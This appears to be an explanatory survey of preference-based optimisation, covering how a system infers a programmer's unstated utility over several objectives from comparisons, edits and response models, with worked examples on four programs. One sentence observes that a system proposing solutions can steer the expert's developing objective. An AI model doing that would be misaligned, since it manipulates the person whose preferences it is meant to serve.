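# Learning an expert's unstated utility from preferences when several objectives must be combined

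## Experts who can compare solutions but cannot state what makes one better

Preference-based optimisation is the search for a good solution when a person's choices are the main guide to what counts as good. Suppose a programmer has two programs that both give the right output. She can say which one she would rather keep, but she cannot write down a formula for a program's worth. A system that searches for better programs on her behalf needs something close to that formula, and has to infer it from choices like this one. The problem belongs to both machine learning and decision analysis, the older field that helps people choose when their aims conflict. The person whose preferences count is the expert, or in much of the literature the "decision maker".

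Choices of this kind are easy to collect. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two completions in random order and counts the one they accept as a vote. The criteria behind the votes are harder to identify. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tried to infer them from such votes, together with choices between chat answers and between edits. They listed candidate criteria such as clarity and error handling, used a language model to mark which program in each pair did better on each, and fitted the weights that best predicted the programmers' choices. The best of the 13 automated judges they tested on the same pairs came out only 6 to 18 percentage points above chance, depending on the kind of coding, even after they excluded pairs on which a judge changed its verdict when the two programs swapped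 places. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The programmers' choices still contain a pattern to learn, since on small sets of 30 examples the majority of a group of human annotators picked the same program as the original user in 67 to 83 per cent of cases.

The same difficulty arises outside code. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone tuning a machine-learning model. They can see its accuracy, training time and memory use and judge the model overall, but often cannot express that judgement as a closed formula.

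### The task in symbols

Start with the space of candidate solutions, $\mathcal{X}$: every program that the search might consider, unfinished drafts included. A local utility scores a candidate $x$ on one criterion only. With $K$ criteria there are $K$ local utilities, $u_1(x), \dots, u_K(x)$; $u_1$ might score runtime and $u_2$ memory use. An aggregation function $F$ turns these numbers into one,

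$$U(x) = F(u_1(x), \dots, u_K(x)),$$

and the result, $U(x)$, is the scalar utility of $x$. A weighted average is the most familiar aggregation function, and there are many others.

The expert's latent utility is the function that would explain her preferences. Barring mistakes, it is higher for the program she prefers. Neither she nor the system can write it down, so the formula above is an assumption that her view of a program depends only on the $K$ criteria. If the criteria are runtime and memory, $u_1$ and $u_2$ can be measured with a stopwatch and a memory profiler, and only $F$ is unknown. If readability is one of the criteria, its local utility is unknown too.

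From the expert's answers, the system builds a learned utility, $\hat{U}$, its current approximation of the latent one. It must find an $x$ for which $\hat{U}(x)$ is as high as possible while also making $\hat{U}$ more accurate. A search guided by a poor $\hat{U}$ ends at a program the expert dislikes, but if the system waits for a perfect $\hat{U}$ before searching, it uses up her patience on programs nobody would pick. *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation*, a position paper by Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), formulates the task this way. It also gives every utility a time index, to allow for goals that change during the work.

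Hard constraints, such as the requirement that a program compile, determine whether a candidate counts as a solution at all. Soft constraints make a valid solution more or less desirable. For example, using less memory is better even if no specific limit is required. Dutta and colleagues do not always discard candidates that break a hard constraint, since a program that does not run may still have some utility if the expert can easily repair it.

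Programmers do seem to judge this way. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, recruited 49 professional programmers, showed them machine-written code next to a correct reference solution, and collected ratings of its accuracy, its usefulness as a starting point and the effort of fixing it. Of 213 pieces of code that failed their tests, the programmers rated 90 (42 per cent) as at least somewhat useful. Usefulness followed the expected effort of repair almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94, and followed perceived accuracy a little less closely, at 0.87. The 42 per cent is probably not a rate to expect in everyday work, because the study deliberately over-sampled cases in which the tests and the code's similarity to the reference solution disagreed. But it is enough to show that a filter on correctness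 would discard programs that the expert wants to see. (It would also be awkward to score such programs on anything else: a program with a missing bracket has no runtime until someone adds the bracket.)

### Four programs and the Pareto front

Suppose that runtime and memory are the only criteria, with local utilities

$$u_1 = 1 - \frac{\text{seconds}}{10}, \qquad u_2 = 1 - \frac{\text{megabytes}}{1000}.$$

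A program that takes ten seconds scores 0 on runtime, and a faster one scores more. Four valid programs are on offer.

| Program | Runtime | Memory | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 s | 800 MB | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 7 s | 100 MB | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 5 s | 500 MB | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 6 s | 900 MB | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The system can discard D without asking the expert anything. C is faster than D and uses less memory, so the programmer has no reason to take D, however she weighs speed against memory. In the usual terms, C dominates D. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) defines dominance for any number of objectives. One solution dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A also dominates D, but B does not, since D is a second faster than B.

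No such verdict is available among A, B and C. A is the fastest of them and the hungriest for memory, B is the slowest and the leanest, and C sits between the two on both counts. Any move from one to another gains on one criterion and loses on the other. These three make up the Pareto front, the solutions that no available alternative dominates. (Strictly, the front is the set of points (0.9, 0.2), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), and the programs behind them are the Pareto-optimal solutions, but little harm comes of using one name for both.)

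*SURFACE* (2026) notes that Pareto optimality does not by itself determine which trade-offs matter most to the person deciding, so the expert has to supply that information. If she prefers A to B, then $F(0.9, 0.2) > F(0.3, 0.9)$, and the system can rule out, or at least give less weight to, every aggregation function that gives the opposite order. Her answer does not settle where C ranks. Asking her to compare C and D would have been much less informative, because any $F$ that rises with both local utilities already puts C above D. A preference for D could only indicate a mistake or a criterion that the two local utilities leave out.

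*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) sorts methods by when the expert's preferences enter. She can give weights before the search begins, choose from a finished Pareto front afterward, or answer questions during the search. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the first two approaches because experts often can't state the trade-off in advance, and mapping the whole front wastes costly trials when they care about only part of it. There is no such waste with three programs, but it is serious when the front has thousands of points and each takes a day's experiment.

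Dominance also assumes that a higher local utility is always better. That is hard to dispute for seconds and megabytes, but Lin and colleagues mention a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible, so more stiffness is better only up to a point. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) works through six small design problems, some with preferences of this kind. The design with the highest overall preference lay on a Pareto front in only three of the six, even though the test tried every combination of maximising and minimising the two quantities. If the expert can name the stiffness she wants, it is easy to score designs by their closeness to that target, and dominance makes sense again. But if she cannot state the target, discarding the dominated designs may discard the one she wants.

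### Why experts compare instead of giving weights or scores

Asking the programmer directly how much runtime and memory matter is unreliable, because a weight has meaning only relative to the scale it multiplies. Suppose she says that the two matter equally, and the system averages her local utilities. B then beats A, by 0.60 to 0.55. If the memory scale runs to 2000 megabytes instead of 1000, A beats B, by 0.75 to 0.625, although the programs have not changed. To keep her original trade-off, she would have to double the weight of memory relative to runtime. People do not make this correction. In the two experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), the importance weights that participants stated directly did not respond to the attribute's range at all. Methods that made them think about specific ranges did better, though the weights still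 changed less than they should have. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes an example from this work in which doubling the range of vacation days in job offers did not raise the importance of vacation relative to salary, whose range stayed the same.

Overall scores have different weaknesses. Baron found that people who rate options tend to judge a saving as a proportion of the total, so saving ten dollars counts for less on an expensive purchase. A programmer might likewise give more credit for saving 100 megabytes among small programs than among large ones. Scores also depend on how generous the scorer is, which can change over an afternoon. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) compared the two formats in seven online tasks, with 100 workers in each, some giving numbers and others comparing pairs. The tasks ranged from judging the areas of circles to rating advertising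 lines. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and produced fewer errors in six, once the numbers had been converted into comparisons so that both formats could be tested fairly. For circles, the error rate was 6 per cent with comparisons and 17 per cent with numbers. The exception was the advertising lines, where no right answer existed and "error" meant disagreement between workers. Judging software is very different from estimating circles, so the result carries over only to the extent that experts also find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on each.

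*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) reports that about 40 comparisons per person were enough to learn an accurate utility over the outcomes of allocating donor hearts. An allocation policy built on that utility reached 95 per cent of the best achievable value, against 66 per cent for the current US policy. Both figures are measured with the learned utility, so they are evidence that the search for a policy worked, but they are evidence about human values only to the extent that the 40 answers captured them. Comparisons tend to be used even when experts would rather comment than choose. For example, the system of Kobalczyk and colleagues uses a language model to turn free-form comments into pairwise preferences.

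Comparisons are still imperfect. People judge savings by proportion even when they are making a choice. In the best-known example, which Baron takes from Tversky and Kahneman, people will drive twenty minutes to save five dollars on a cheap calculator but not on an expensive jacket. A comparison also shows which of two things is better but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that, for language models, no method that uses only comparisons between single responses can reliably find the model people would most prefer, because these comparisons don't show whether fixing a factual error in one answer outweighs better style in another. The problem arises because people compare responses while the developer has to choose a whole model. It is less pressing for A, B and C, where the expert compares the things she is choosing between, but it returns when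 she judges a large program piece by piece.

### Three views of the task

Researchers disagree about what the comparisons are for. Some assume that the expert has a fixed utility before anyone asks her a question, and that her comparisons reveal it. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, describes roughly this assumption as general in learning from human feedback. Dutta and colleagues hold instead that the objective is only partly formed at the start, and that the expert and the system form the rest together as they work. Others would keep the objectives separate and bring in the expert's preferences afterwards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) considers a related policy in machine learning, and gives conditions under which it is best to train a predictor without preferences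 and then apply them to its output.

The views differ on which aggregation function, if any, can represent the trade-offs an expert actually makes. They also lead to different advice on how a system should divide its effort between asking questions and trying out solutions while the learned utility is still rough. Another question is what happens when a search optimizes the learned utility so strongly that it starts to favor solutions that score well because of errors in that utility. It is also an open question whether the expert's utility stays the same while the system is learning it.

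## The view that the expert has a fixed utility and comparisons reveal it

The programmer can have a fixed utility, in the sense this view needs, without having a number in mind for every program. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) restates a standard theorem: for a finite set of options, a utility function represents a person's preferences exactly when those preferences meet two conditions. First, she must never prefer both $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$. Second, if she prefers $x$ to $y$, then for any third option $z$ she must prefer $x$ to $z$, or $z$ to $y$, or both. A programmer who meets both conditions chooses as if she were maximising a utility, whether or not she could describe it.

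The expert's inability to state her utility is not evidence that she lacks one. Native speakers can tell which of two sentences is grammatical without being able to state the rule, and linguists work out rules from such judgements. Likewise, a programmer who cannot say how much weight she gives memory still reveals something about that weight whenever she accepts an extra second of runtime to save 100 megabytes. Her choices may even be better evidence than her own account, because directly stated weights are unreliable.

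Real experts also contradict themselves. Defenders of the view hold that the utility stays fixed and that the answers contain errors. They connect the two with a response model, an assumption about how differences in utility produce answers.

### Response models

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an early response model in 1927, and it is still in use. He assumed that a person perceives each option's utility plus a random error, and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that she picks $x$ over $y$ is

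$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{U(x)-U(y)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the probit model. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry worked with the logistic model,

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(x)-U(y))/s}},$$

which follows from the same story if the errors have a slightly skewed distribution, the Gumbel. The noise scale $s$ plays the part of $\sigma$. In both models the expert tosses a coin between equally good options and becomes more reliable as the gap grows. Economists such as Daniel McFadden later let the utility depend on measurable attributes, so that a model could predict choices between options that nobody had compared.

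Suppose the programmer's aggregation function is a weighted sum, with weight $w$ on time and $1-w$ on memory. From the local utilities of the three programs on the Pareto front,

$$U(A) = 0.2 + 0.7w, \qquad U(B) = 0.9 - 0.6w, \qquad U(C) = 0.5.$$

If she never makes mistakes, "B over A" means $w$ is below 0.54, and "A over C" means it is above 0.43. B scores higher than C at any $w$ below 0.67, so the system can determine the whole order without asking her to compare B and C.

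If she does make mistakes, each answer gives less information about $w$. At $w = 0.5$ the scores are 0.60 for B and 0.55 for A, so a logistic expert with a noise scale of 0.1 picks B only about 62 per cent of the time. (The probit model with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives 64 per cent.) She even picks D over C about 8 per cent of the time, although C dominates D. The answer "B over A" therefore no longer rules out $w = 0.8$. An expert with that weight would give it about 3 per cent of the time, so the answer multiplies the odds of 0.5 against 0.8 by about 19. The system would have to ask her about A and B more than 40 times to be 95 per cent sure that the majority of her answers matches her true preference. This assumes that she judges afresh each time instead of repeating an answer she remembers.

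A poor response model can distort the estimate even if the utility is fixed. For example, adding a third option that is clearly worse than B can draw people from A to B, which neither formula allows for. De Peuter and colleagues show that this effect is compatible with a fixed utility. In their model, a person has noisy impressions of each option's overall utility and of which option is better on each attribute, and she combines them sensibly. Seeing that B beats the third option slightly raises her estimate of B's utility, which can change her choice without changing the utility itself.

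They tested the idea on data in which participants chose the more compact of two voting districts. They fitted a utility to the choices and compared the order it implied with rankings that people had produced separately. Agreement was 0.162 for the Bradley–Terry model and 0.622 for their own, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is probably the best evidence for the view in this literature, since it suggests that choices and rankings reflect one underlying order once the response model improves. But judging compactness is closer to judging a shape than to expressing a taste, and the comparison rests on only six sets of rankings. On a fourth dataset, about alternative-fuel cars, a rival model that learns context effects from the data predicted choices better than theirs.

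### Learning a utility with no fixed formula

A weighted sum may be the wrong formula for the expert's utility. In an example from Benavoli and Azzimonti, Alice is choosing the temperature of her home. Her utility has three peaks because she likes different temperatures for exercising, working and relaxing, and no single weight on warmth can describe this utility. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, showed how to learn such a utility from pairwise comparisons without first choosing a formula for it.

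A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the utilities of any finite set of options have a joint normal distribution, and a function called the kernel sets how closely the utilities of two options move together. A common kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\right),$$

so that similar options have similar utilities. Describe each program by its two local utilities, for instance, and set $\kappa$ to 10. Before any answers come in, the correlation is then 0.37 between the utilities of B and C and only 0.01 between those of A and B. Evidence that B is good raises the estimate for C as well, but on its own it hardly affects the estimate for A.

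Each answer shifts probability towards the functions that make it likely under the probit formula. The exact result has no simple form, so Chu and Ghahramani approximate it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable utilities. The expert does not have to supply $\kappa$ or $\sigma$, since the method picks the values that make her answers most probable overall. For a new pair of programs $r$ and $s$, it predicts

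$$P(r \succ s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_r-\mu_s}{\sigma_*}\right), \qquad \sigma_*^2 = 2\sigma^2 + \Sigma_{rr} + \Sigma_{ss} - 2\Sigma_{rs}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the estimated utilities. The term $2\sigma^2$ is the expert's own error, and the remaining terms are the system's uncertainty about the difference between the two utilities.

Further answers can reduce the system's uncertainty about the expert's utility, but not the noise in her answers. Suppose the estimated difference in utility between two options is 0.05, with $\sigma = 0.1$, and the system's uncertainty about that difference has a standard deviation of 0.3. The predicted probability that she prefers the option with the higher estimated utility is then 56 per cent. If further answers confirm the estimate and remove the uncertainty, the probability rises to 64 per cent, and the noise in her answers keeps it from going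 higher. The system needs to distinguish this noise from its own uncertainty when choosing its next question.

This uncertainty measures how much the utilities that fit the answers still disagree, assuming that the kernel and the response model are right and that the answers come from one fixed utility. It doesn't include the chance that the utility depends on something missing from the description of the programs.

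Chu and Ghahramani tested the method on five standard datasets of measured quantities, such as house prices. They turned these into preferences by treating the higher number in each pair as preferred. After training on 100 to 1000 pairs, the method got 12 to 18 per cent of new pairs wrong, compared with 13 to 20 per cent for an existing method based on support vector machines. The difference was statistically significant on three of the five datasets. No human expert took part, so the test shows that the method can recover a hidden function from comparisons, but not whether people have such a function.

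An ordinary kernel is flexible, but it contains no rule that faster is better, so after a few answers the learned utility may still put D above C, which a weighted sum with positive weights never does. Other methods drop the utility and train a classifier to predict which of two options the expert prefers. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that such methods can represent circular preferences, but need a lot of data to learn regularities like transitivity, which a utility guarantees. These methods also provide no score for a search to maximise.

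### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the expert is a player and not just a source of data, as she was in the models so far. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The expert and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, which depends on her utility, but at the start only she knows it. The machine does best by learning her utility from her actions, and she does best by acting in ways that help it learn.

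In the game, the system has a reason to ask questions because the answers can help it deliver a better program. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on time. If it delivers a program without asking, B is the better choice, with an average utility of 0.60 against 0.55 for A. If it first asks her to compare A and B, and she answers correctly, it can deliver the one she prefers, for an average of 0.705. The question is worth asking as long as the time and patience it takes reduce her utility by less than 0.105.

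The expert is more active here, but the game usually still assumes that her utility is fixed. It also assumes that she "knows" her utility, which is stronger than assuming she can compare two programs. If she cannot write her utility down, this must mean that she acts as though she knew it.

### What comparisons can and cannot identify

Error-free answers reveal only how the expert ranks the options. If $U$ explains a set of choices, so does any function that rises whenever $U$ rises, because it ranks every pair the same way. The earlier answers could bound $w$ only because utility was assumed to be a weighted sum, which already fixes how utilities relate to seconds and megabytes. Even with that assumption, programmers with weights of 0.45 and 0.53 give identical answers to every question about the four programs.

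The programmer's errors help the system learn the sizes of the differences in utility. If the logistic model is right and she picks B over A 62 per cent of the time, B's utility exceeds A's by about half a noise scale. If she also picks A over C 62 per cent of the time, the two gaps are equal, which error-free answers about these programs could not show, however many she gave. With enough answers, the system can learn every difference in utility relative to the noise scale, although the zero point remains arbitrary.

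Comparisons reveal the size of the expert's utility gaps only if the response model is right. Suppose she picks the better option 62 per cent of the time in one pair and 99 per cent of the time in another. The utility gap in the second pair is about 9.2 times the gap in the first under a logistic model, but about 7.5 times under a probit model. Both ratios come from the same answers, and the two models rank all the options identically.

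Knowing the order of the programs is enough if the system only has to find the best among known alternatives, but not when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one search procedure always returns A, while another returns B or C with equal chance, and both programmers value a gamble by its average utility. For the programmer with a weight of 0.45 on time, the gamble is worth 0.565 and A is worth 0.515. For the programmer with a weight of 0.53, the gamble is worth 0.541 and A is worth 0.571. They should therefore choose different procedures, even though they gave identical answers about the four programs. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, by Shao, Cohen and colleagues, makes the same point with two route planners. One sometimes finds a good route and sometimes a bad one, while the other always finds a mediocre route. Comparing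 single routes does not show which planner the user would prefer.

Even if the noise model is exactly right, it measures utility by how reliably the expert tells two options apart, but a decision under uncertainty depends on how much she would risk to get one instead of the other. A programmer might reliably spot that one program is a tenth of a second faster and still care very little about the difference. The safest course is to ask the expert about gambles directly.

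### How many comparisons fix the weights

Shao and colleagues do this for $K$ objectives combined in a weighted sum. Their method asks the expert which she likes most among the options that do best on each objective. It then mixes that option with a "do nothing" option of zero utility, and adjusts the mixture until she has no clear preference between it and another option.

In the running example, A is best on runtime and B on memory, and the programmer prefers B. Let the zero option be a program that takes ten seconds and 1000 megabytes. The system then asks whether she would rather have A for certain, or B with probability $p$ and the zero program otherwise. At $w = 0.5$ she is indifferent when $0.60\,p = 0.55$, so $p$ is about 0.917. The system does not know $w$, but it can solve

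$$p\,(0.9 - 0.6w) = 0.2 + 0.7w$$

and recover 0.5. By halving the range of $p$ with each question, it confines $w$ to between about 0.495 and 0.51 after five error-free answers. The simple comparisons had left it between 0.43 and 0.54.

With more objectives, the same procedure yields ratios between utilities, and solving a system of linear equations gives the weights. No other option's scores can be a linear combination of the rest, and choosing these options well is much of the work. Shao and colleagues prove that $O(K\log(K/\epsilon))$ comparisons suffice for $K$ objectives, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest difference in utility that the expert can notice. The number of comparisons therefore grows only a little faster than the number of objectives.

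The guaranteed bound on the loss from acting on the estimated weights grows with the cube root of $\epsilon$, so an expert has to be eight times as discerning to halve it. Asking more questions does not remove this limit, because it comes from the expert's own discernment. In one version of the theorem, the bound also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A second version avoids this by using a threshold, set in advance, to leave out nearly redundant options.

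The proof also assumes that she makes no random errors and says "indistinguishable" when the difference is at most $\epsilon$. A logistic expert with a noise scale of 0.1 would answer the last two of the five questions above almost at random, because they involve differences of about 0.01, and the system would need to repeat them many times.

Simulations suggest that a system can make useful recommendations well before it has learned accurate weights. De Peuter and colleagues tested this on a car's crash structure, with three objectives, and a drainage network, with six. In both, about ten questions were enough to find designs close to the best available. The simulated designers answered according to the same model the system used to interpret their answers, an advantage no system has with a real designer.

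### Answers that depend on something unrecorded

A response model treats inconsistency as random error around one utility, but some inconsistency has a cause that is missing from the system's data. For example, Alice's preferred temperature depends on whether she is exercising, which a record of her answers may omit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context. If several people supply the answers, each person's identity is hidden context too.

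They prove that when the system fits a single logistic utility to such answers, the result ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others. The theorem assumes that questions cover all pairs equally often and that there is no shortage of data, so collecting more answers would not change this result.

Imagine that 80 per cent of the programmer's work is for servers, where her weight on time is 0.6, and the rest is for phones, where it is 0.1. She never makes mistakes, but the system doesn't record which kind of job she has in mind.

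| Program | Utility, servers | Utility, phones | Mean utility | Average share of wins against the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the system must pick one program for all her work, the fitted utility favors A because A wins most of the comparisons, even though B has the higher mean utility. A wins narrowly on servers and loses by a lot on phones, but each comparison counts the same whatever the margin.

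The ranking also depends on which other programs the system asks about, and a fixed utility should not depend on that. If servers made up 60 per cent of her work, questions about A and B alone would put A ahead, but questions about all four programs would put B ahead, because B beats C in both settings and A does not.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted utility ranks options in the same order as their mean utility if the hidden influence adds a random amount to each option's utility, drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution. Ordinary noise, such as Thurstone's normal errors, fits that description, which is why the response models above work when nothing systematic is missing. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of mean utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited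 data. If the system can record the context, the problem largely disappears, because it can learn one utility for servers and another for phones.

If it cannot, it may still be able to detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues learn a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number, and a wide distribution suggests that the judgements conflict. They tested this on reward models, the neural networks that serve as the learned utility when developers train a language model on human preferences. In half of their data, raters judged which answer was more helpful, and in the other half, which was less harmful. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harm. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so for about 4 per cent, but was no better than chance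 at judging helpfulness. Scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution reduced the rate for the mixture to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) changes how the system fits a single utility, and uses an example to explain why the usual fit fails. Seventy per cent of people slightly prefer a new option to the status quo, by one unit of utility, and thirty per cent strongly oppose it. With logistic noise, the first group picks the new option 73 per cent of the time, and the second group almost never does. The new option wins about 51 per cent of all comparisons, so the fitted utility favours it. Stronger opposition from the minority would not change this, because they already choose the status quo almost every time.

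The usual fit tries to match how often each option wins. The sign estimator looks only at whether the learned utility puts each pair in the same order as the answer, and picks the utility that agrees with as many answers as possible:

$$\hat U = \arg\max_{U}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}(U(x_1)-U(x_2))\big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the person chose $x_1$ and 0 otherwise. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the order of mean utilities if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the mean. Under that condition, the majority in every pair prefers the option with the higher mean. The usual fit can still get the order wrong in such cases, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown, because it has to reconcile the sizes of all the majorities at once.

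Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. A language model played each of them, based on a real person's answers to a long survey, and judged pairs of chatbot responses. The researchers measured error as the angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights, which is 0 degrees for a perfect estimate and about 90 for a random one. With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator reduced this angle from 63 to 41 degrees and the share of pairs put in the wrong order from about 13 per cent to just under 8. The simulated population did not meet the symmetry condition, so the method can help in some cases its proof does not cover, but this experiment did not test it with real people.

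The sign estimator follows majorities, so it cannot help in a case as lopsided as the paper's own example, where the new option wins a majority. It also cannot help with the programmer who divides her time between servers and phones. Four in five of her answers favour A over B, so the sign estimator would also put A first.

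## The view that expert and system form the objective as they work

The programmer who divides her time between servers and phones has a definite utility for each, and the system's only difficulty is that it cannot tell which one she is using when she answers. On a new and complicated project, she may not have a definite utility. If someone asks her in the first week how much speed she would give up for code that is easier to change, she may have no answer, because she has not yet seen either kind of program. On the constructive view, her objective is still incomplete, and working through candidate solutions helps to complete it.

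Decision analysts took this position well before machine-learning researchers did. One of them, the French analyst Bernard Roy, distinguishes a positivist conception of the work from a constructivist one in *Two conceptions of decision aiding* (Roy, 2010), though he does not consider the two incompatible. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, put the constructivist side more strongly. They write that multi-criteria decision aiding assumes the expert's preferences among the options do not exist in her mind before the process starts. The analyst's questions should help to shape those preferences, and the models are tools for thinking. Preference learning, by contrast, usually takes the fixed-utility view.

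### How decision aiding builds a preference

Robust ordinal regression, one of the methods that Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe, starts by asking the expert to compare a few options she knows well. For two criteria, the system assumes that her utility is a sum,

$$U(x) = v_1(u_1(x)) + v_2(u_2(x)),$$

where the curves $v_1$ and $v_2$ can have any shape as long as they never fall. Many pairs of curves will usually reproduce her answers, and the method keeps them all instead of choosing a best fit. It then tells her which preferences hold under every remaining pair of curves (the "necessary" ones) and which hold under at least one (the "possible" ones).

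Suppose the programmer has said only that she prefers B to A. No pair of curves compatible with that preference ranks D above any of the other three programs, but C could still come first, second or third. The system shows her this, and she looks closely at C, which she had passed over because it is not the best on any objective. If she decides that she prefers C to B, the full order must be C, B, A, D.

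A system that allowed only weighted sums would now be in trouble. "B over A" requires a weight on time below 0.54, and "C over B" requires one above 0.67. To detect such conflicts, the method looks for the largest margin $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

$$U(x) \ge U(y) + \varepsilon$$

for every answer "$x$ over $y$". Here the best weight is about 0.58 and the margin is −0.05, so any weighted sum gets at least one answer wrong. Hüllermeier and Słowiński give the expert three ways out. She can take back an answer, carry on with a model that reproduces her answers imperfectly, or switch to a richer model. In this case curves would be rich enough. They can express that she wants to stay within five seconds and 500 megabytes and cares little about doing better than that.

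A response model would have treated one of her two answers as a probable slip. Robust ordinal regression leaves her to resolve the conflict, which is an advantage if she has just learned something about what she wants. But the basic method has no model of error, so a slip that doesn't conflict with her other answers rules out the right curves without warning.

The loop ends when the expert finds the recommendation decisive and convincing. Someone who believes in a fixed utility would want more than that, since the expert might be convinced but wrong. They could still use the method, because the calculations are the same whether her preference for C formed when she looked at it or already existed.

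### A utility with a time index

Dutta and colleagues bring the constructive idea to work that an expert shares with a language model, such as writing software. (Hüllermeier is one of the authors.) Their position paper argues for a framework and begins to formalise it, but reports no experiment that tests it. In the notation used so far, the scalar utility becomes

$$U_t(x) = F_t\big(u_{1,t}(x), \dots, u_{K,t}(x)\big),$$

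where $t$ marks the stage the work has reached. The expert may change how she trades runtime against memory, which changes $F_t$. She may also come to judge readability differently, which changes one of the local utilities, or add a criterion that she had not thought of.

Even a small change in weight can reverse a preference. At a weight of 0.5 on time, the programmer prefers B to A. If the weight rises to 0.6 during the project, A beats B by 0.62 to 0.54, and her early answers now favor the wrong program. The system therefore has to decide how quickly to discount old answers. Discounting them quickly leaves it with less evidence, and a comparison this close can take dozens of noisy answers to settle. If her weight changes in the meantime, the system may never settle it. A fixed utility avoids this problem because all her answers remain relevant.

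In this framework, the system also contributes to the objective. For example, it might point out that two of the expert's requirements conflict, or propose a program that makes her care about something new. $U_t$ then depends partly on what the system showed her, so the system can steer her.

### Moving between specification, diagram and program

An expert can compare two one-page specifications by reading them, but not two programs of 10,000 lines. Dutta and colleagues therefore search over several levels of abstraction. A specification describes in words what the program should do, a diagram shows its parts and how they connect, and the program itself is the most concrete level. The search can move down by working out a specification in more detail, or back up if the resulting programs are disappointing.

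To compare specifications, the system needs utilities for them as well. The framework lifts these from the concrete level by aggregating over refinements, the more concrete solutions that carry out an abstract one. If $R(s)$ is the set of programs that carry out specification $s$, then

$$U_t(s) = \mathrm{Agg}\,\{\,U_t(x) : x \in R(s)\,\},$$

where $\mathrm{Agg}$ could be the maximum, the average or something in between.

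Comparing specifications by their maximum value rather than their average can change which one wins. Suppose one specification leads to either B or D, and another to either A or C. With a weight of 0.5 on time, B is worth 0.60, D 0.25, A 0.55 and C 0.50. The first specification has the higher maximum, 0.60 to 0.55, but the lower average, 0.425 to 0.525. The maximum is appropriate if the system is certain to find the best program that a specification allows. If it finds the better program with probability $p$ in each case, the first specification is the right choice only when $p$ is above about 0.83.

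The utility of a specification thus depends on both what the expert values and how well the system writes programs. A better code generator could reverse her preference between the two specifications without changing how she values any program. An observer who saw only her choices of specification might wrongly conclude that her values had changed.

### Edits as evidence

Experts often edit a draft instead of comparing it with another. If the programmer changes $x$ to $x'$ and keeps the result, she presumably thinks $x'$ is better, so the edit is evidence that $U_t(x') - U_t(x)$ is positive. The system can treat the edit as the answer "$x'$ over $x$" and put the difference into a response model as usual. It can infer slightly more if it accounts for the effort of editing, because she would not have made the edit unless the improvement was worth more to her than the effort.

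For example, suppose she adds a cache to C, which stores results so that the program need not compute them again. It now takes 4 seconds instead of 5, and 550 megabytes instead of 500, so its local utilities go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.45). With weight $w$ on time, the gain is

$$0.1w - 0.05(1-w) = 0.15w - 0.05,$$

which is positive when $w$ is above 0.33. If the effort was worth 0.02 to her, $w$ must be above about 0.47. Together with an error-free "B over A", this one edit confines the weight to between 0.47 and 0.54.

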